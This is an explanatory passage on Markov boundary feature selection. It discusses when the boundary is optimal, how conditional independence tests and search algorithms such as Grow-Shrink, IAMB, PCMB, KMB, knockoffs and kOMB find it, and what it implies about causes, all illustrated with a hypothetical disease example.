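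A preference for small sets can also go wrong when the only probabilities available are frequencies in the training examples. Kohavi and John discuss FOCUS, an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of features that determines every label in the training data. If the labels are diagnoses and the features include each patient's social security number, FOCUS selects only that number. No two patients share one, so it determines every diagnosis in the training data, but it is useless for predicting a new patient's diagnosis.

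### Yes/no decisions can need fewer features

Suppose a doctor is deciding which patients to treat, and considers a missed case of the disease about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Treatment is the better choice when P(Y=1 | X) exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss, which is about 0.45 here.

In the disease example, the probability of disease is above 0.45 only for people with a cough and no allergy, at 0.774 for smokers and 0.471 for non-smokers. The best rule is therefore to treat everyone who has a cough and no allergy. The doctor doesn't need to ask about smoking, although smoking is in the boundary and changes the probability of disease by about 30 percentage points among treated patients.

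Other cut-offs need other features:

| Cut-off | Patients to treat | Features needed |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.774 | nobody | none |
| 0.471 to 0.774 | smokers with a cough and no allergy | S, C, A |
| 0.404 to 0.471 | everyone with a cough and no allergy | C, A |
| 0.150 to 0.404 | everyone with a cough, except non-smokers with an allergy | S, C, A |
| 0.087 to 0.150 | everyone with a cough | C |
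| 0.051 to 0.087 | everyone with a cough, and smokers without an allergy | S, C, A |
| 0.024 to 0.051 | everyone who coughs or smokes | S, C |
| 0.014 to 0.024 | everyone except non-smokers with an allergy and no cough | S, C, A |
| below 0.014 | everybody | none |

A doctor who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm uses a cut-off of 0.1 and needs only the cough.

Nilsson and colleagues give an even simpler example for the usual cut-off of one half. The only feature, X, ranges from 0 to 1, and the probability that Y = 1 is X ÷ 2. X is strongly relevant and makes up the whole boundary, since the probability rises from 0 to 0.5 as X increases. But the probability never exceeds one half, so the most accurate rule always outputs "no" and doesn't use X.

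They use this example to correct Kohavi and John, who had concluded that the most accurate classifier must use every strongly relevant feature. Kohavi and John informally describe a feature as strongly relevant if the best possible classifier performs worse without it, but their formal definition requires only that the feature change the probabilities. Smoking meets the formal definition at every cut-off, but at a cut-off of 0.45 the doctor's decisions are just as good without it.

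Nilsson and colleagues prove that the smallest feature set for the most accurate yes/no rule never includes anything outside the boundary, as long as every combination of feature values is possible and ties at exactly one half have probability zero. If changing one feature changes the rule's output, the probability of Y must have crossed one half. The feature is therefore informative given all the others, which makes it strongly relevant. So the boundary is always enough for a yes/no decision, though it sometimes includes features the decision doesn't need. Peña and Nilsson treat finding the smallest set that allows the fewest errors as a separate problem.

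### A feature that affects only the variance

With numerical targets, the boundary can also include a feature that doesn't improve predictions. Suppose two bus routes to the airport both take 30 minutes on average. The first takes between 28 and 32 minutes and the second between 15 and 45, with all times in each range equally likely. The route belongs to the boundary of the travel time because it changes the probabilities of different times. But knowing the route doesn't improve a prediction judged by squared error, since the best estimate is 30 minutes for both routes.

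To have a 95% chance of arriving on time for a plane, a passenger needs to allow 31.8 minutes for the first route and 43.5 minutes for the second.

Wan and colleagues exclude such features from their theorem by assuming that every boundary feature affects the mean. They call the exception a "degenerate case", but many real quantities are more variable in some conditions than in others. The exception can't arise with a yes/no target, because its mean determines both of its probabilities.

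### Learners that can't use the boundary

So far the predictor has had access to P(Y | X) and could compute any function of the features. Real learning algorithms search a limited family of functions, and the best features for an algorithm depend on that family. Kohavi and John therefore define the optimal feature subset for a particular learner as the one with which it produces its most accurate classifier. They recommend finding this subset with a wrapper, a method that runs the learner on different subsets and compares the results. Methods that search for a Markov boundary are instead filters, which select features from the data without running the learner.

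One of their examples has three yes-or-no features, with all eight combinations equally likely. Y is "yes" if X₁ and X₂ are both "yes", or if X₃ is. All three features are strongly relevant. Suppose the learner can only produce rules that join conditions with "and", such as "X₁ and not X₂". Its best rule is to copy X₃, which is right in seven of the eight combinations and wrong only when X₃ is "no" and the other two are "yes". Adding a condition on X₁ or X₂ makes the rule worse. For this learner the optimal subset is {X₃}, even though the boundary contains all three features.

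A column outside the boundary can also help a learner. Kohavi and John's example is a restricted perceptron, which multiplies each feature by a weight and outputs "yes" if the sum is greater than zero. Suppose its only feature is body temperature, and it should output "yes" above 38 degrees. No single weight works, because a positive weight gives "yes" at every temperature above zero and a negative weight gives "no". Adding a column that contains the number 1 for every patient solves the problem, even though the column is irrelevant by any definition because it never varies. With a weight of 1 on temperature and −38 on the new column, the sum is positive exactly when the temperature is above 38.

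Kohavi and John believe that cases like the constant column are rare in practice and that one should generally remove irrelevant features. Redundant columns that help a learner are probably more common. For example, suppose the target is the exclusive-or of two coins, X₁ and X₂, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and the learner can only output a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. With the two coins alone, its best estimate under squared error is always 0.5. Adding a column for the product X₁ × X₂ lets the learner compute the target exactly as X₁ + X₂ − 2 × (X₁ × X₂). Statisticians often add such columns to linear models for this reason. The boundary is still {X₁, X₂}, because the product adds no information once both coins are known.

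A learner may use all its features and still use them badly. Naive Bayes treats features as independent given the target. Kohavi and John tested it on an artificial target in which all the relevant features play the same role, so a filter would have no basis for choosing among them. Removing any one of these features nevertheless made Naive Bayes more accurate.

### When the claim holds

Defenders of the boundary accept that it isn't optimal for every learner and every loss. Tsamardinos and Aliferis argue that any practical method of feature selection has to consider both, and that neither filters nor wrappers are inherently better. In their summary of that work, Aliferis and colleagues call the search for a universal definition of relevance futile. They then give two conditions under which the boundary is the optimal solution for faithful distributions:

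- the learner can learn the probabilities of the target given the boundary;
- the measure of success requires perfect estimates of the target's probabilities from the smallest number of features.

The first condition excludes the learner that can only join conditions with "and", and the second excludes the doctor with a fixed cut-off. The second condition also requires the measure of success to favor fewer features, because otherwise the full table would do equally well.

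Many learners come close to meeting the first condition if they have enough data. Nilsson and colleagues call a learner consistent if its classifier approaches the best possible one as the number of training examples grows, and they note that researchers have shown a wide variety of algorithms to be consistent. But a consistent learner with few examples may still be far from the true probabilities.

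Only the correct probabilities minimize expected logarithmic loss, and the same is true of squared error when the target is yes or no. If the true probability of disease is p and the predictor outputs q, the error in q adds (p − q)² to the expected squared error, which is zero only when q equals p. Under such a loss, a predictor that lacks a strongly relevant feature must assign the same probability to some patients whose true probabilities differ, so its expected loss is higher than it could be with that feature.

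The whole boundary is worth keeping even when the final output is only yes or no. If two patients differ in only one feature and have different probabilities of disease, any cut-off between those probabilities gives them different decisions. Every boundary feature is therefore necessary at some cut-off, and no other feature is necessary at any. A doctor who will always use a cut-off of 0.45 can stop asking about smoking, but a doctor who uses 0.5 needs to know whether a coughing patient without an allergy smokes.

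## How the boundary is found from data

The calculations so far used known probabilities, but a hospital has to work out from its records which columns form the boundary. Most search methods do this with a series of statistical tests, each checking whether a feature is independent of the target given certain other features.

### Conditional independence tests

Take 1,000 smokers whose records match the probabilities in the disease example exactly. To find out whether the allergy is informative about the disease once we know about the cough, we count the patients in each combination:

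| Cough | Allergy | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 192 | 56 |
| yes | yes | 57 | 84 |
| no | no | 48 | 504 |
| no | yes | 3 | 56 |

If the allergy were uninformative given the cough, the disease would be about equally common with and without an allergy in each cough group. Of the 389 smokers with a cough, 249 (64%) have the disease. We would therefore expect about 90 of the 141 who also have an allergy to have the disease, but only 57 do.

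The G-test combines these gaps into one number. Averin and colleagues give the formula, in which the sum runs over all the cells of the table:

G² = 2 × the sum of observed count × ln(observed count ÷ expected count)

In this table G² is about 54. If the allergy were uninformative, G² would average about 2 here by chance (about 1 for each group that the conditioning features create, when the variables are yes-or-no) and would exceed 9.2 in only 1% of samples. Since 54 is above 9.2, the allergy counts as informative at the 1% significance level.

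A G² below the threshold means only that the test found no dependence. With 100 smokers in the same proportions, G² would be 5.4 and the test would miss the allergy. Search methods would still treat the variables as independent, so in small samples they leave out real members of the boundary.

The opposite error is to include a useless feature. Testing 10,000 useless features once each at the 1% level produces about 100 of these errors. When Peña and colleagues searched a table of 139,351 features, one method gave better results at a level of 0.01%.

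### Why large conditioning sets are a problem

Every yes-or-no feature in the conditioning set doubles the number of groups, which leaves fewer patients in each. Suppose the hospital has records of 300 smokers. By the usual large-sample approximation, a test at the 1% level that conditions on the cough detects the allergy almost 90% of the time. If the test also conditions on advertising and the clinic visit, which add nothing, the rate falls to about 64%. Two more useless yes-or-no features lower it to about 30%.

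Peña and colleagues skip any test with fewer than five rows of data per degree of freedom. For yes-or-no variables, this means five rows per combination of values of the conditioning features, so conditioning on ten features requires 5,120 rows and conditioning on twenty requires more than five million.

For continuous measurements, the most common test uses the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing the linear effects of the conditioning features. Each conditioning feature reduces precision about as much as losing one row of data, so this test handles large conditioning sets better. But a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence only under restrictive assumptions, such as that all the variables follow a joint normal distribution.

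### A limit on all such tests

A test that conditions on yes-or-no features can compare patients whose records match exactly. If blood pressure is measured precisely enough, no two patients have the same value, so a test that conditions on it has to compare patients whose values are close.

Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that no test of conditional independence is reliable for every continuous distribution. If a test wrongly reports dependence in at most 1% of samples, whichever conditionally independent distribution the data come from, then it also reports dependence in at most 1% of samples when the variables are conditionally dependent. It is therefore no better at detecting dependence than a test that reports it at random 1% of the time.

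An apparent dependence always has another possible explanation. In principle, the far decimal places of a patient's blood pressure could determine both the allergy and the disease. The two would then be independent given the exact blood pressure, but no finite sample could distinguish this from a real dependence.

A useful test must therefore assume something about the data, for example that patients with similar blood pressures have similar risks. Shah and Peters's own test, the generalised covariance measure, predicts the feature and the target separately from the conditioning features and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. Any learning method can make the predictions, but the test is valid only if the predictions approach the true means as the data grow. The test would also miss a feature like the bus route to the airport, which changes how variable the travel time is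 but not its mean.

The theorem doesn't cover tables with a fixed number of categories, such as the disease example. The G-test works on such tables given enough rows, but it may need far more than anyone has.

### Grow-Shrink

Margaritis and Thrun published Grow-Shrink in 1999. According to Aliferis and colleagues, it was the first published search method with a proof that it finds the boundary. It adds every feature that looks informative given the features already chosen, then removes those that have become redundant.

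Suppose the columns of the disease table come in the order V, G, S, A, C, and that every test gives the right answer:

| Step | Feature | Given | Result | Candidate set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow | V (clinic visit) | nothing | dependent | V |
| Grow | G (advertising) | V | dependent | V, G |
| Grow | S (smoking) | V, G | dependent | V, G, S |
| Grow | A (allergy) | V, G, S | dependent | V, G, S, A |
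| Grow | C (cough) | V, G, S, A | dependent | V, G, S, A, C |
| Shrink | V | G, S, A, C | independent | G, S, A, C |
| Shrink | G | S, A, C | independent | S, A, C |
| Shrink | S | A, C | dependent | S, A, C |
| Shrink | A | S, C | dependent | S, A, C |
| Shrink | C | S, A | dependent | S, A, C |

The clinic visit and advertising entered the set because the features that make them redundant, the cough and smoking, weren't in it yet. The allergy entered through explaining away, because a clinic visit suggests a cough.

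The growing phase goes through the table repeatedly until a pass adds no variables, which matters for spouses. If the allergy came first in the order, the first pass would leave it out, because an allergy alone is no evidence about the disease. A later pass would add it, after the visit or the cough had entered.

When growing stops, each feature outside the candidate set is individually uninformative given the set. For the set to be a blanket, the outside features must also be jointly uninformative. Peña and colleagues show that the search is correct if the distribution has the composition property, meaning that features that are uninformative separately are also uninformative together. They state the result for IAMB, a close relative of Grow-Shrink, but the proof doesn't depend on the order in which features enter. Composition is a weaker condition than faithfulness. If a distribution is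 faithful to a graph and some of its variables aren't recorded, the distribution of the recorded ones still has the composition property, even when it isn't faithful to any graph.

### IAMB

The order of the columns affects how much data Grow-Shrink needs. In the example, the algorithm tested the cough conditional on four features, two of which didn't belong in the conditioning set.

*Algorithms for Large Scale Markov Blanket Discovery* (Tsamardinos, Aliferis and Statnikov, 2003) points out that Grow-Shrink ranks the features once, by how strongly each is associated with the target on its own. In the disease example, this would put the cough ahead of the clinic visit and smoking ahead of advertising, so neither useless feature would enter. But the allergy would come last, because it has no association with the disease on its own. In a table with thousands of columns, many useless features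 could enter before a spouse such as the allergy is tested, and each would make the later tests less reliable.

The incremental association Markov blanket (IAMB) method re-ranks the remaining features after every addition, by their association with the target given the features already selected. Either the cough or smoking enters first. Once the cough is in, the clinic visit adds no information, and the allergy becomes informative. Advertising never outranks smoking, because it is informative only through smoking. If the measures of association are accurate, IAMB adds smoking, the cough and the allergy in some order and then stops.

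In tests on simulated networks with up to 1,000 variables, IAMB's advantage over Grow-Shrink was larger when the boundary contained more spouses. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking of the features and 50 is a random one, IAMB averaged 92 and Grow-Shrink 87 for a target with one spouse, compared with 87 and 74 for a target with four. Tsamardinos, Aliferis and Statnikov still recommend the simpler rankings for samples of fewer than 300 rows, because measuring association given a growing set of features takes a lot of data.

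Ranking by association can also make IAMB add a feature that it later has to remove. In an example from Peña and colleagues, a station sends a number from 0 to 3 through two relays. One relay registers only whether the number is at least 2, and the other only whether it is odd. A receiver combines their messages into a number, with a little noise. The boundary of the original number consists of the two relays, but the receiver's number is more informative than either relay alone. IAMB therefore adds the receiver first, then both relays, and then has to remove the receiver. Peña and colleagues' variant, KIAMB, picks the best feature from a random subset at each step, so repeated runs can reach the boundary in fewer steps.

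### Finding the parents and children first

IAMB still conditions on the whole candidate set, so it needs a very large sample when the target's boundary is large. HITON-MB and MMMB, both from 2003, and Peña and colleagues' PCMB avoid this by using the graph. In a faithful distribution, an arrow joins a feature to the target exactly when no set of other features makes the two independent. Finding one small set that makes them independent is therefore enough to rule out an arrow.

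In the disease example, the search has three steps:

1. **Find the disease's parents and children.** The cough separates the clinic visit from the disease, and smoking separates advertising from it. The allergy is independent of the disease to begin with. Nothing separates smoking or the cough from the disease, so these two remain.
2. **Find their parents and children in turn.** Smoking's other neighbour is advertising, and the cough's are the allergy and the clinic visit. Any spouse of the disease must be among these.
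3. **Check each candidate for a shared child.** Take the set that separated the candidate from the disease and add the neighbour that the two have in common. For the allergy, that means adding the cough to the empty set, which makes the allergy and the disease dependent. The allergy is therefore a spouse. For the clinic visit, the separating set already contains the cough, so nothing changes and the visit stays out. The same is true of advertising and smoking.

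None of this requires conditioning on more than one feature at a time, whereas Grow-Shrink conditioned on four. Peña and colleagues note that PCMB also needs to condition on at most one feature at a time when the graph is a tree, with only one path between any two variables, however large the boundary is.

One variable in Pigs, a benchmark network with 441 variables, has a boundary of 68 features. In tests with 500 rows of data, PCMB found all 68 and IAMB found 4% of them. Testing one of these features conditional on the other 67 would require more than 10²⁰ rows under the five-row rule, even if every variable had only two values.

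On Alarm, a medical network with 37 variables and smaller boundaries, PCMB and IAMB each found about half of the true members with 100 rows and about 92% with 20,000. With 20,000 rows, almost all of PCMB's selections were correct, compared with 94% of IAMB's.

### Errors in the early versions

HITON-MB and MMMB came with proofs of correctness, but Peña and colleagues found mistakes in both. Small changes to the disease example reproduce these mistakes.

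Suppose people with an allergy also go to the clinic for prescriptions, which adds an arrow from A to V. The visit still isn't in the boundary of the disease. Without conditioning, the two are dependent through the cough. Conditioning on the cough blocks that path but opens another, Y → C ← A → V. The visit and the disease become independent only after conditioning on both the cough and the allergy. The early methods conditioned only on sets of the disease's apparent neighbours, which don't include the allergy, so they wrongly kept the visit as a parent or child.

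A symmetry check corrects this error. If an arrow joins two variables, each must appear in the other's list of parents and children. A search for the visit's neighbours finds the cough and the allergy, which together separate the visit from the disease. The disease is therefore not on the visit's list, so the check removes the visit from the disease's list. Tsamardinos and colleagues introduced this check in 2005 and 2006, and Peña and colleagues also identified the need for it. Aliferis and colleagues consider such cases rare in practice and warn that the check multiplies the running time for little gain in accuracy.

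Suppose instead that the table also records whether patients live in a city, and that living in a city makes both smoking and allergies more common. Living in a city isn't in the boundary of the disease. The two are independent given smoking, but conditioning on the cough as well makes them dependent again, through the allergy. MMMB could then wrongly add living in a city as a spouse, as if it and the disease had a common child.

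HITON-MB made the opposite mistake. It dropped a candidate if any set containing one of the target's neighbours separated the candidate from the target. Smoking separates the allergy from the disease, so HITON-MB would drop the allergy even though it is a real spouse. PCMB avoids both mistakes because it tests a candidate only with a neighbour it shares with the target. City life is a neighbour of smoking but not of the cough, so PCMB never tests it with the cough.

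### Search without independence tests

Score-based methods compare networks instead of testing features one by one. A network scores higher if it makes the data more probable and lower if it is more complex, and the boundary consists of the target's parents, children and spouses in the highest-scoring network. Ling, Guo and colleagues point out in *Gradient-based Causal Feature Selection* that the computation needed to learn a network grows exponentially with the number of variables. Local methods such as SLL and S2TMB therefore build networks only around the target, from the current candidates and newly added features.

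Ling and colleagues presented an alternative, GCFS, at the 2025 IJCAI conference. It gives every possible arrow a numerical weight, with zero meaning no arrow, and trains a neural network to reconstruct each variable from the variables with arrows into it. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero.

The weights also have to describe a graph without cycles. GCFS borrows a condition for this from NOTEARS, an earlier method for learning whole networks:

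tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

Here W is the matrix of weights, W ∘ W is W with every entry squared, d is the number of variables and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The matrix exponential adds up all walks along the arrows, and its diagonal counts those that end where they started. If the graph has no cycles, the only such walks are the d walks that never leave their starting node, so the difference is zero. Because the condition is a smooth function of the weights, the program can adjust all the weights gradually instead of trying one graph after another. It reads the target's parents and children from the final weights and repeats the training for each child to find the spouses.

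In *Practical Markov Boundary Learning without Strong Assumptions* (2023), Wu, Jiang and colleagues proposed a criterion based on prediction. Their method, KMB, uses kernels, which are formulas for how similar two cases are. Kernels allow prediction from a huge collection of functions of the features, such as squares and products, without listing them. The criterion measures how much variation remains after the best such prediction, both in the target and in functions of it, so it can detect a feature that affects only the target's variance.

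Wu and colleagues prove that the boundary minimises this remaining variation, but they also prove that the full feature set does. Identifying the boundary therefore requires finding the smallest set that reaches the minimum. KMB first ranks the features by repeatedly removing the one that matters least. It then goes through them from most to least important, keeps those that improve predictions on held-out cases, and stops after a fixed number of features in a row bring no change.

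The phrase "without strong assumptions" in the title means that KMB doesn't require linear relationships or a particular type of variable. Shah and Peters's theorem suggests that it still needs some assumptions. It relies on relationships being smooth enough for a kernel to learn from the available cases.

### Knockoffs

Unlike these methods, model-X knockoffs limit how many of the selected features are false positives. Emmanuel Candès, Yingying Fan, Lucas Janson and Jinchi Lv published the method in 2018. It looks for the strongly relevant features, which form the boundary whenever every combination of feature values is possible.

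The knockoff method generates a fake copy, or knockoff, of every feature without using the target. Swapping any feature with its copy must leave the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. A learning algorithm is then given the originals and copies together, and each original's score is its importance to the algorithm minus the importance of its copy. A feature that is uninformative about the target given the other features is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many of the large positive scores are due to chance.

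To keep the expected share of false selections below 10%, one selects the features with scores of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + the number of scores at or below −t) ÷ (the number of scores at or above t) ≤ 0.1

If 30 features score above the threshold and 2 score below its negative, the ratio is 3 ÷ 30, which is just low enough, so the method selects all 30.

The guarantee holds no matter how the target depends on the features, but it requires knowing the joint distribution of the features or estimating it well. Shah and Peters's theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many boundary features the method misses. Because of the 1 in the numerator, a limit of 10% requires at least ten selections, so the method would select nothing in the disease example, which has three boundary features.

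### Searching for combinations

Forward search fails when the target is the exclusive-or of two coins, because neither coin alone is informative about the target. Grow-Shrink and IAMB return the empty set, and methods that start by looking for parents and children discard both coins.

A search that started with all the features and only removed them would keep both coins, since each is informative given the other. KMB's ranking step works in this direction. If the search used independence tests, however, its first test would have to condition on all the other features. With 21 yes-or-no features, that test would need more than five million rows.

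In July 2026, *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* introduced kOMB, a version of Grow-Shrink that can add several features at once. For each feature outside the candidate set, kOMB looks for up to k companion features that make the feature informative about the target, and checks that no small group of features already in the set makes the dependence disappear. If the feature passes, kOMB adds it and the necessary companions. A shrinking phase follows as before.

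With k = 1, kOMB tests the first coin given the second, finds a dependence and adds both. For the parity of three coins it needs k = 2, because each coin is informative only when the other two are known. With k = 0, kOMB works much like Grow-Shrink.

The experiments with three coins used samples of 100 rows and a target that followed its rule 90% of the time. The measure of accuracy is the F1 score, which combines the share of selected features that are correct with the share of the true boundary that the method found. A perfect score is 1. On parity, Grow-Shrink scored 0.03, kOMB with one companion scored 0.05, and kOMB with two companions scored 1.00.

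Companions also helped in another test, where each coin was informative on its own and the target was usually 1 if exactly one of the three coins was 1. This distribution is faithful to its graph, but in a small sample the association between a single coin and the target can disappear by chance. Grow-Shrink scored 0.31, and kOMB with two companions again scored 1.00.

Looking for combinations is expensive. A table with 1,000 features contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples.

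### Tests and data needs

The table compares the work needed to find one target's boundary. The data needs listed for methods that use independence tests apply to categorical features.

| Method | Work | Data needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grow-Shrink | a few passes over the table, with one test per feature in each | grow exponentially with the size of the boundary |
| IAMB | one calculation per feature for every feature that enters | grow exponentially with the size of the boundary |
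| HITON-MB, MMMB, PCMB | up to about 2ᵐ tests per feature if the target has m parents and children, then a similar search for each neighbour | depend on the shape of the graph, not on the size of the boundary |
| Score-based search | no tests, but a cost that grows exponentially with the number of candidates | enough rows to estimate the probabilities in each network |
| GCFS (gradient) | no tests, but 1.5 to 10 minutes of training in simulations with 50 to 1,500 variables | accuracy still rising between 1,000 and 5,000 rows |
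| KMB (kernel) | no tests, but repeated calculations with a matrix that has a row and a column for every case | 500 to 1,000 rows in simulations |
| Knockoffs | no tests, but a model with twice as many features | enough rows, with or without labels, to estimate the distribution of the features |
| kOMB | a number of tests that grows roughly as nᵏ⁺¹ for n features | enough rows to condition on k companions and a few other features |

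### How accurately the methods recover the boundary

To score a search method, one has to know the true boundary, so most comparisons use data simulated from a known network. Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 rows with 50 variables and varied the kinds of relationships. The F1 scores were:

| Method | Categorical, linear | Categorical, nonlinear | Continuous, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAMB | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
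| HITON-MB | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| S2TMB (score-based) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| SLL (score-based) | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| KMB | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The methods perform fairly similarly on linear data, so much of KMB's lead comes from nonlinear relationships, including combinations like exclusive-or, which Wu and colleagues designed it to find.

Ling and colleagues also simulated nonlinear relationships. With 50 variables and 1,000 rows, GCFS scored 0.46 and EEMB, a recent method based on independence tests, scored 0.44. With 1,500 variables and 5,000 rows, GCFS scored 0.59 and EEMB scored 0.33, but GCFS took ten minutes and EEMB took 1.5 seconds. Part of the gap in scores may come from the independence tests rather than the search, because the standard test for continuous data detects only linear relationships. On measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in human cells, for which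 biologists have an agreed network, GCFS scored 0.67 and EEMB scored 0.64.

Scores from different simulations aren't comparable. S2TMB scored 0.60 in a test by Wu and colleagues and 0.12 in one by Ling and colleagues, though both tests used 50 variables and 1,000 rows of continuous, nonlinear data.

The kOMB experiments used four standard benchmark networks, with 5,000 rows from each. The targets were the ten variables with the most neighbours, which makes the task harder than average.

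| Method | Alarm | Insurance | Barley | Mildew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow-Shrink | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| HITON-MB | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| MMMB | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| kOMB, up to one companion | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| kOMB, up to two companions | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

On Alarm and Insurance, the differences between kOMB and MMMB are small compared with the standard deviations of the scores, which are between 0.11 and 0.19. On Barley and Mildew, one companion helped much more, but a second made the results worse. Variables in these networks have many possible values, so conditioning on another variable splits the data into very small groups. The second companion also raised the running time on Barley from about one minute to more than five, while HITON-MB needed one second.

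Some of kOMB's advantage over the older methods could come from its switch to a different independence test when the groups become too small for the G-test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the companions. The switch can't explain the drop from one companion to two on Barley and Mildew, since both versions use the same tests.

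## What the boundary says about how the data arose

The boundary {S, C, A} is enough for predicting the disease. Someone who wants to prevent the disease needs to know what causes it, and the boundary helps with that only under further assumptions. The arrows in the graph have to represent direct causes, the distribution has to be faithful to the graph, and the table has to include every common cause of two or more of its columns. Each member of the boundary is then one of three things:

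- a direct cause of the disease, such as smoking;
- a direct effect of the disease, such as the cough;
- another direct cause of one of those effects, such as the allergy.

"Direct" means that no other column in the table, such as a measurement of tar in the lungs, lies in between.

### Predicting and intervening

The list of members doesn't show which role each one plays. A boundary's three members could be three causes, three effects or, as here, one of each kind. Intervening on a member changes the disease only if that member is a cause.

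Among smokers, 64% of those with a cough have the disease, compared with 8% of those without. Suppose a medicine stops every cough. The disease rate among smokers is still 30%, because the cough is a result of the disease. Researchers write "do" for a value that somebody has imposed:

P(Y=1 | S=1, C=0) = 0.08

P(Y=1 | S=1, do(C=0)) = 0.30

The upper line is about smokers who happen not to cough, and the lower line is about smokers whose coughs somebody has stopped.

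Curing allergies doesn't prevent the disease either. In a group of 1,000 smokers, 300 would have the disease whether or not their allergies were cured. But a cure would make a cough a stronger sign of the disease. If nobody in the group had an allergy, 310 would cough, and 240 of those (77%, up from 64%) would have the disease.

Smoking is different, because if the same 1,000 people had never smoked, about 100 of them would be ill. Features outside the boundary can matter too. For example, a ban on cigarette advertising would prevent some cases if it led fewer people to smoke.

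An intervention can also change the boundary, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide who coughs, then gives each person either an irritant or a cough suppressant. Coughing is then no evidence about the disease, so the allergy has nothing to explain away, and the boundary shrinks to {S}. A model trained on the earlier records would still output a high probability of disease for anyone who coughs, and it would often be wrong.

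### Which arrows the data can settle

To tell which members are causes, one has to know which way the arrows point. Independence tests can't always determine this, because two graphs may be Markov equivalent, meaning that they imply the same conditional independences. Two directed acyclic graphs are equivalent when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents aren't joined to each other.

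In the disease example, the tests settle three of the five arrows. Disease and allergy are independent but become dependent once the cough is known. This happens only at a collider, so the arrows must run Y → C ← A. Once the cough is known, the clinic visit adds no information about the disease, so the cough is not a collider between disease and visit, and the third arrow must run C → V.

That leaves advertising, smoking and the disease. Advertising is informative about the disease until one knows about smoking, so smoking is not a collider. Three arrangements fit:

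- G → S → Y
- G ← S → Y
- G ← S ← Y

In the last of these, the disease makes people smoke. The records can therefore show that the disease causes the cough, but not whether smoking causes the disease, which a public health agency would most want to know.

Without the allergy column, the remaining variables form a single line with no collider, and the tests can't orient any arrow. A second cause of smoking would help in the same way. Suppose the hospital also records whether each patient's parents smoked, and that this is unrelated to advertising and affects the disease only through smoking. Advertising and parental smoking would be independent until one knew whether the patient smokes, so both arrows would have to point into smoking. If the disease also caused smoking, advertising would help predict the disease among smokers. It doesn't, so smoking must cause the disease. When no such column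 exists, orienting the arrows requires an experiment or outside knowledge, for example that the patients started smoking years before they fell ill.

### Hidden common causes

Real datasets rarely include every common cause. Suppose smoking causes both the disease and yellow fingers, but the hospital records only the disease and yellow fingers, not smoking. Yellow fingers then enter the boundary because they are evidence of smoking, although they neither cause the disease nor result from it.

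Other columns can also join the boundary. Suppose that half of all patients smoke, so 20% have the disease overall, and that 95% of smokers and 23% of non-smokers have yellow fingers. A patient with yellow fingers then has a 26% chance of disease. If the patient works with a dye that stains everyone's fingers, the yellow colour is no longer evidence of smoking, and the chance returns to 20%. Working with dye therefore joins the boundary, even though it is unrelated to the disease. If the hospital doesn't record the patient's job but records stained clothes, which the dye also causes, then stained clothes join the boundary instead.

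Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables*, describe the boundary for tables like this one. They use a double-headed arrow for a pair such as yellow fingers and the disease, where neither causes the other and a hidden variable causes both. The boundary still includes the target's parents, children and spouses. It also includes:

- every variable that a chain of double-headed arrows connects to the target or to one of its children;
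- the parents of all those variables.

Yellow fingers and stained clothes enter through such a chain, and working with dye enters as a parent of yellow fingers. In the earlier paper on recursive decomposition, Li and colleagues use a more compact rule, linking two variables if they are adjacent in the graph or if some path between them consists entirely of colliders. The allergy meets this condition too, since the cough is a collider between it and the disease.

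### Selection bias

The way cases were selected can also add variables to the boundary. Suppose a hospital admits everyone who has the disease or a broken leg, and no one else, and the data cover only admitted patients. An admitted patient without a broken leg must then have the disease. A broken leg is therefore in the disease's boundary in these data, although the two are unrelated in the general population.

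Li, Zhang and colleagues give an example from genetics. Researchers grow cells over many generations before measuring gene activity, and faster-growing cells gradually take over the sample. If gene 1 and gene 2 both affect growth, their activity becomes correlated among the surviving cells, even if neither affects the other. If an unmeasured regulator also controls both gene 2 and gene 3, an analyst who ignores both the selection for growth and the regulator could conclude that gene 1 causes the activity of the other two.

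Neither problem makes the boundary worse for prediction. Li, Zhang and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, its members are still exactly the features that are informative about the target given all the others. But the boundary describes only the cases in the data, so a model that uses broken legs as a predictor would do well on admitted patients and badly on everyone else.

### Finding causes near the target

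Li, Zhang and colleagues' method, LoCaLS, looks for the direct causes and effects of one target while allowing for hidden causes and selection bias. It works outwards from the target:

1. Find the target's boundary by testing each column against the target, given all the other columns.
2. Learn a graph over the target and its boundary.
3. Keep the parts of that graph that are guaranteed to agree with a graph of the whole table, and discard the rest.
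4. Repeat the process for other variables that could help orient the target's edges, until every edge is settled or no useful variable remains.

Step 3 is necessary because a graph of a few columns can be misleading. The boundary always contains enough information to decide whether an edge joins the target to another variable, but it may not contain enough to orient the edges among the other variables. LoCaLS therefore drops those orientations until it has examined those variables.

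With perfect independence tests and faithfulness, LoCaLS finds every direct cause and effect that a search of the whole table could identify. That is less than one might hope. For the disease example, the conclusions depend on whether hidden common causes are possible:

| Edge | If the table includes every common cause | If hidden common causes are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking and disease | one causes the other | either may cause the other, or something hidden causes both |
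| Disease and cough | the disease causes the cough | the cough doesn't cause the disease |
| Allergy and cough | the allergy causes the cough | the cough doesn't cause the allergy |
| Cough and clinic visit | the cough causes the visit | the cough causes the visit |

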